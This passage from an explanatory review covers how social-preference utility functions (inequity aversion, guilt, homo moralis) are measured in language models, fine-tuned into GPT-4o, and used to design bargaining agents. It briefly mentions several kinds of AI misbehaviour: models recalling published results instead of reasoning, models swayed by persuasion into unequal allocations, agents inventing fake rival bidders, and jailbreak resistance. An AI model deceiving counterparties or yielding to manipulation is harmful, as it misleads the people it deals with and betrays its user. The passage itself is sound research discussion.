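The dislike of inequality, q, was close to zero in both settings. Cook and colleagues, by contrast, report strong inequality aversion, but they tested different models on different tasks. Many of the one-shot choices also varied the price of giving, which is fixed in the ordinary dictator game. The low q therefore supports the suspicion that many equal splits come from habit or a general concern for others, although a test on the same models would be needed to confirm it.

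Abels and colleagues then gave the models 24 personas with different priorities. The estimates broadly followed the instructions, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between intended and estimated weights in the games. Personas meant to ignore the other player's money averaged an s of 0.05, and those meant to care only about it averaged 0.93. The estimates did not reflect finer distinctions. Intended values of one-third and one-half for w, the weight on money, both produced estimates of nearly 0.5.

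The parameters from one game also helped predict choices in another. In most cases they predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as assuming that the model followed its persona perfectly. This is better evidence of a stable pattern than a good fit within one game, because the pattern carried over to different rules and payoffs. The one-shot choices predicted behavior in the games less reliably.

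### Are models repeating published experiments?

The dictator and ultimatum games appear in thousands of articles and textbooks, and models have probably been trained on many of them, so a model that offers 40 percent might be reproducing a famous result. Cook and colleagues found that models' explanations of their answers often referred to the research literature. The currency version seemed to work partly because it steered models away from that literature. Cook and colleagues also cite work by Lorè and Heydari in which more advanced models often recognised a game and recalled its standard solution.

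Araujo and Uhlig, by contrast, read the explanations that accompanied the offers and judge that copying published results plays little or no role. But they warn that such explanations don't reliably show how a model arrived at an offer, so the absence of citations in them is weak evidence. Offers of 90 percent are better evidence against simple copying, since no well-known experiment reports them as normal. Polachek and colleagues used the original instructions, yet nine out of ten models failed to reproduce the steady decline in offers as stakes rise, which is also better evidence than the missing citations.

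A model can also draw on its training data without repeating a particular number. It may have learned that people share in dictator games and that players in the ultimatum game fear rejection, and then confused the two, as Phi 4 seems to have done. Relying on training data is harder in unfamiliar games with randomly chosen payoffs. Abels and colleagues used 500 such scenarios for each game, and the models' generosity largely disappeared. Familiarity might explain why the same models looked so generous in choices adapted from well-known experiments, but the two kinds of task also differ in other ways. Rewording the familiar choices while keeping the payoffs the same would help show whether familiarity was responsible.

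## Using these models to design AI agents

An AI agent that buys, sells or bargains for someone can use a utility function to predict how other people will respond, to represent its user's wishes, or to limit what it does to others. An agent selling a bicycle, for example, needs to know which prices buyers will refuse and how much the seller minds getting the better of a stranger. It also shouldn't invent a rival bidder, even if the seller would like the result.

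The best function for predicting people's behaviour is the one that fits it most closely, including their spite. When people can refuse an offer, that function combines inequity aversion with reciprocity, and the agent needs the full distribution of α, not just the average. An agent that used only Nunnari and Pozzi's average would offer about 2.4 out of 10, and everyone with an above-average α would refuse. The estimates of α should also come from a similar task, because they are much higher in bargaining games than in choices people make alone.

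An agent that represents a user needs to reflect how much the user cares about others and what that user thinks is right. Population averages can serve only as a starting guess.

Limits have to apply to actions as well as payoffs. An outcome-based function cannot forbid a lie that makes both sides richer. A function that adds a weighted norm score to the money can prevent the lie, but only if the gain from lying is small enough. If honesty scores 1, lying scores −1 and the weight is 3, the agent will lie for any gain above 6. A strict ban requires removing the action from the agent's options, and the designer must know which actions the people affected consider unacceptable. Leaving such limits to a language model's default behaviour is risky. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) found that models dividing resources among others favoured the largest total, often producing severe inequality,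 and that persuasion easily changed their decisions.

### Working out what one user wants

Buchanan and Foster point out that users cannot state their preferences in advance for every decision an agent might face. When the instructions don't cover a decision, the agent acts on the model's default preferences. The alternative is to learn the user's preferences from their choices.

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, studied how people infer each other's motives from their choices. Participants repeatedly chose between two pairs of payoffs or predicted another participant's choices. Every amount was drawn at random from 1 to 5. The model starts with a range of possible values for the other person's self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt, and after each choice gives more weight to the values that made that choice likely.

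For example, suppose an agent thinks its user's β is equally likely to be 0 or 0.6. The user then chooses 3 each over 5 for themselves and 1 for a stranger. With a λ of 1 in the logit rule, a user with a β of 0 would choose the equal split 12 percent of the time, and one with a β of 0.6 would choose it 60 percent of the time. The agent should therefore think that 0.6 is about 83 percent likely. A very altruistic user might make the same choice, so the agent could also offer either 3 each or 3 for the user and 5 for the stranger. An altruist would take the second option and an envious person the first.

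Most participants valued a stranger's payoff about one-ninth as much as their own. They disliked being ahead more than being behind, but the people who had to predict these choices initially expected the reverse. A designer's intuition about users may be equally unreliable.

Even accurate estimates don't determine what the user wants the agent to do. For example, it isn't obvious whether a reluctant sharer's agent should share the money or help its user avoid the situation.

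### Turning a utility function into training examples

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour. Buchanan and Foster used it to give an open model chosen attitudes to risk, and the model's investment choices closely matched those attitudes. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried to make one copy of GPT-4o self-interested and another moral. The original model cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs, and describing the desired character in the prompt didn't solve this.

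The training examples come from a sequential prisoner's dilemma. Each player is equally likely to have either role, so a strategy has three parts: what to do when moving first, after the other player cooperates, and after the other player defects. Lu and colleagues created the examples as follows:

1. They drew whole-number payoffs between 0 and 100, with T > R > P > S.
2. They assumed that 33 percent of opponents cooperate when moving first, 28 percent return cooperation and 11 percent cooperate after a defection. These were the averages for people in van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment.
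3. They calculated the best strategy for a player who cares only about expected money, or for a *homo moralis* with k = 0.5, who gives equal weight to expected money and to what they would earn if the opponent used the same strategy.
4. They wrote out the instructions, the game, the calculation and the answer as a short dialogue.

With the payoffs of the running example, a self-interested first mover expects 0.28 × 3 = 0.84 from cooperating and 0.11 × 5 + 0.89 × 1 = 1.44 from defecting. Defecting also pays more for the second mover, so a self-interested player defects in all three situations. The best strategy for *homo moralis* is to cooperate first, return cooperation and answer defection with defection. This is worth 2.13 on average, compared with 1.44 for always defecting. Punishing defection does not violate the moral part of the formula because, if everyone cooperated first, nobody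 would meet a defector.

Each model received 400 examples. For 80 percent of them, Lu and colleagues kept only payoffs for which other kinds of player, such as altruists and inequality-averse people, would choose differently. Otherwise a model might have learned to give the right answers by following one of those other preferences.

### How the tuned models play

Lu and colleagues tested each model 50 times on six versions of three games. Each choice was between two options. In the ultimatum game, for instance, the proposer offered either an equal split or a fixed unequal one.

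| | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates first** | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| **Returns cooperation** | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| **Cooperates after defection** | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| **Trust game: invests** | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| **Gives money back** | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| **Ultimatum game: offers equal split** | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
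| **Accepts unequal split** | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

As second movers in the prisoner's dilemma, the models behaved much as they were trained to. The self-interested model always defected. The moral model returned cooperation every time in five of the six versions, but only 32 percent of the time in the sixth. That is the only version in which the pair earns more in total when just one player defects than when both cooperate, and *Homo moralis* should also defect there.

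Other results conflict with the utility functions. The self-interested model always cooperated when moving first, although defecting would have earned more given its own stated beliefs about the opponent. Lu and colleagues suspect that too many of its training examples had cooperation as the best first move. The model also gave money back in more than half of the trust games, although keeping it always earned more. In the most unequal ultimatum game, a responder got 15 by accepting and 10 by rejecting. The self-interested model never accepted and the moral model accepted 2 percent of the time, although neither utility function gives a reason to refuse.

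Lu and colleagues also fitted a utility function with envy, guilt and morality to the models' choices. The moral model's weight on morality (k) was 0.41, fairly close to the target of 0.5, but its weight on guilt (β) was 0.44 when it should have been zero. The self-interested model's k was 0.17, further from its target of zero than the original GPT-4o's 0.05. The training changed how the models played, but it didn't give them the two intended utility functions.

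### From the training game to cars and prices

Lu and colleagues also asked the models about self-driving cars that must sacrifice either their passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. On a scale from 0 to 100, the self-interested model's willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives was 88 when the other passenger was a coworker and 20 when it was a relative. The moral model's scores were 67 and 66. Lu and colleagues interpret the self-interested model's gap as a response to personal stakes, and the moral model's similar scores as equal treatment of everyone. But the original GPT-4o scored 71 and 66, almost the same as the moral model. Also, a player who cares only about their own money has no reason to distinguish a relative from a coworker.

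In another test, two copies of a model sold competing products for 300 rounds. The equilibrium price for a single round was 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged 1.93. Under a prompt that stressed long-run profit, the average price was 1.84 for GPT-4o, 1.73 for the self-interested model and 1.64 for the moral one. Under a prompt that encouraged undercutting, the averages were 1.53, 1.48 and 1.44, in the same order.

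Low prices are good for customers, but *homo moralis* would choose higher ones. A seller who asks what would happen if both sellers charged the same price has a reason to charge more, since both then earn more. With k = 0.5 and the study's demand formula, two such sellers would charge about 1.71 in a single round. The utility function doesn't include the customers' money. The moral model may have learned a general idea of fairness, or the training may have changed its pricing in some other way. The differences are also uncertain because the study had only three runs for each pair of models and prompt.

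On standard safety tests, the tuning made GPT-4o more resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards and left its factual accuracy about the same. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and prompting, which failed with it, may work with newer ones. The models that Abels and colleagues tested followed written priorities fairly well without fine-tuning.

### Learning agents that dislike inequality

Researchers had built inequity aversion into simpler agents years earlier. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five agents by reinforcement learning, in which agents try out actions and repeat those that bring more reward. Each agent earned a point for every apple it collected, minus the Fehr-Schmidt penalties for being behind or ahead of the others. Because agents collect apples at different times, the researchers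 compared running totals in which recent apples counted more.

In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. Purely selfish agents did badly. Agents with guilt learned to cooperate, with two of the five doing most of the cleaning. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many in one area. Envy worked better in this game, and a single envious agent could protect the apples by fining the others. But each fine took 1 from the agent's reward and 50 from its target's, which wiped out much of the group's gain from protecting the apples. Agents with guilt avoided these losses but were easy to exploit, and cooperation required most of the group to feel guilt.

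Later papers still use these agents for comparison, including *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), which combines altruism with fairness. The original agents could see everyone's rewards, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) instead let each agent learn what earns it a reward and apply this to what it sees happening to the others. In the cleaning game, inequality-averse agents of this kind produced more than agents that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent got more than twice as much.

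In the apple-picking game, agents that saw the true rewards produced the highest total, but one agent got almost all of the extra. A high total can therefore come with poor outcomes for the other agents. With the method of Mohamed and colleagues, an agent estimates how others feel by how it would feel in their place, so it can misjudge people who value things differently.

### What people expect from a machine acting for someone

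A designer might build an agent to follow the norms people apply to each other. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested whether people also apply those norms to machines. They asked 2,658 people to rate choices in dictator and ultimatum games, and paid them extra for matching the most common rating, as Krupka and Weber had done.

In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK each rated how appropriate it was to divide £10 in each of the 11 possible whole-pound ways. Half judged a person who made the decision, and half judged a language model to which the person had delegated it. An equal split got the highest average rating in both cases, but people considered most divisions less appropriate when the model chose them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the model's average rating was lower by 0.10 for giving nothing, 0.21 for giving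 £4 and 0.20 for giving half. The difference was statistically significant for every amount from £0 to £7 but not for larger amounts. Nearly twice as many people gave their highest rating to handing over the full £10 when the model decided.

In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the US rated how appropriate it was to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game. When a model rejected offers for someone, the ratings didn't differ significantly from those for a person. When a model made the offer and a person responded, participants rated rejecting a low offer about as appropriate as when a person had made it. But they rated rejecting an offer of more than half as more appropriate, by 0.12 to 0.17 points. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people see such offers as unfair to the model's own user.

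Human norms therefore cannot simply be copied to machines. The best action may be the same, but the ratings of the other actions differ, and a norm-based utility function uses all of them. The ratings fell unevenly, which could change the division an agent chooses. A uniform fall would leave that choice unchanged, but would still matter when deciding whether to delegate the choice to a machine at all. The higher ratings for rejecting a machine's generous offers also have no counterpart in the norms for people.

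The cause may be delegation rather than the machine. Niszczota and Antoniou compared a model acting for someone with a person acting for themselves, but they didn't include a human agent acting for someone else. People might also object to a human agent who gives away a client's money. The participants rated behaviour and didn't play the games. In a study that Niszczota and Antoniou cite, people who did play rejected low offers more often, and high offers less often, when the offers came from an AI than when they came from a person. Both of Niszczota and Antoniou's samples came from rich Western countries.

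### How people treat machine partners

Many studies find a "machine penalty", meaning people cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reviews this research and reports that people are more willing to exploit machines and feel less guilty about it. Rewards and punishments can reduce the machine penalty. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) cites an experiment by Dvorak and others in which people behaved less prosocially in several two-player games when they knew the other player was GPT.

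Researchers have mostly estimated α and β from games between people, so these estimates may not accurately predict how people treat machines. In the running example, someone whose β is 0.5 towards people but 0.25 towards machines would cooperate with a cooperative person but exploit a cooperative machine.

The penalty can vary. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with GPT-5.2. People cooperated in 49 percent of rounds without communication and in 84 percent when they could chat with the model before the first round. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. When they could chat before every round, people cooperated about eight percentage points more with the model than with another person, though the difference was only marginally significant.

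When people could chat every round, an estimated 40 percent cooperated unconditionally with the model, compared with 15 percent when the partner was a person. The experiment had no pairs of people who couldn't chat, so it doesn't show whether people cooperate less with the model than with a person when chat isn't possible. The games were also repeated, so the results may not carry over to one-shot play.

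Whether a partner is labelled human or AI may matter less in groups. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that when people received only anonymous feedback about the group as a whole, the group's behaviour predicted cooperation and the label made no difference.

### Why an AI that always cooperates may lose its users

A designer could also make an agent unable to defect. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models what happens when people can choose between this "moral AI" and an unconstrained one. Some people are selfish, and the others are conditional cooperators, who get an extra benefit b when both sides cooperate. People can't see each other's preferences, but they see which AI the other side has chosen before the two AIs play a prisoner's dilemma for them.

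Ao and Wu illustrate the model with the running example's payoffs and b = 3, so mutual cooperation is worth 6 to a conditional cooperator. Without AI, conditional cooperators cooperate only if they think their partner is at least 50 percent likely to cooperate. If they make up less than half the population, everyone defects.

Moral AI can change this because it makes a promise to cooperate credible. Suppose nobody uses it yet and one conditional cooperator adopts it. Another conditional cooperator will respond by cooperating, so the adopter gets 6 instead of 1. A selfish partner will defect, leaving the adopter with 0 instead of 1. If x is the share of conditional cooperators, adoption is worthwhile when 5x exceeds 1 − x, that is, when x is above one-sixth. Moral AI can therefore produce some cooperation when conditional cooperators make up between one-sixth and one-half of the population.

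But selfish people benefit the most. If one-third of the population are conditional cooperators, 60 percent of them, or 20 percent of everyone, adopt moral AI. Selfish people then earn 1.8 on average, because they exploit the adopters, while conditional cooperators earn only 1.16. Ao and Wu assume that preferences spread when the people who have them earn more money, so the share of conditional cooperators falls. As it approaches one-sixth, demand for moral AI falls to zero. Everyone then defects, as they would have without the technology, but there are fewer conditional cooperators than before.

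Ao and Wu consider three changes to the model:

- **Partners don't always see which AI the other side uses.** The commitment becomes less useful, so people stop adopting it sooner. If partners see the choice 80 percent of the time, adoption ends when the share of conditional cooperators reaches 21 percent, and more of them remain.
- **The moral AI sometimes lets its user defect.** This makes it more attractive to users. If it does so 10 percent of the time, adoption continues until the share falls to about 15.5 percent, which erodes cooperative preferences further.
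- **People can refuse to interact.** There is then an equilibrium in which everyone uses moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Both types earn 3, so cooperative preferences no longer decline. But there are also equilibria in which selfish people still earn more.

The argument is purely theoretical. It depends on random matching and on higher-earning preferences spreading, which may take much longer than the lifetime of an AI product. Even without evolution, though, an agent that must cooperate with everyone is easy to exploit, and its user will do better if it can recognise unconstrained agents and refuse to deal with them.

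### Should an agent copy people at all?

How people behave doesn't settle how an agent ought to behave. Few designers would want an agent to exploit others without guilt just because many people treat machines that way. An unflattering model of people is just as useful for predicting what they will do. But the distinction matters more when the agent represents a user, who may regret some of their own choices, and most when setting limits on what the agent does to others. Someone has to choose and justify those limits. Lu and colleagues chose a k of 0.5 for their moral agent, whereas the estimate for people in the experiment they used was 0.10.

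Representing a user can also conflict with protecting others. In the car survey that Lu and colleagues used, people who imagined travelling with a relative rated saving the most lives at about 60 out of 100, but rated their willingness to buy a car that does so at only about 27. An agent that buys what its user wants would often choose a car that protects its passengers even when more pedestrians would die. Describing preferences more accurately would not resolve this conflict, because the pedestrians have no say in the purchase.

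People also disagree about what is fair, which average results don't show. Capraro and Perc note that personal norms vary between cultures and possibly even within a family. When the agent represents one user, it can learn what that user considers fair from their choices or by asking. Limits that protect everyone are harder to set, but some outcomes are still less defensible than others. In the example based on Cappelen and colleagues' experiment, an agent acting for the first player could treat anything from 500 to 800 out of 1,000 as open to negotiation and refuse to take 900, which none of the three fairness ideals allows. Someone still has to decide which ideals to include.

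Results from small money games may not carry over to real tasks either. People's generosity often persists at higher stakes, but the models that Abels and colleagues tested were far less generous in games than in one-shot choices. The moral model's low prices in Lu and colleagues' pricing test may have been welcome, but its utility function did not predict them. Designers can partly address this by measuring an agent's behaviour in the task itself. The makers of the bicycle-selling agent could record which offers buyers refuse, ask buyers and sellers to rate its tactics, and check whether its choices change when the instructions are reworded. These tests would cost little compared with the sales the agent might handle, but they would have to be repeated whenever the makers changed the model or gave the agent a different kind of work.
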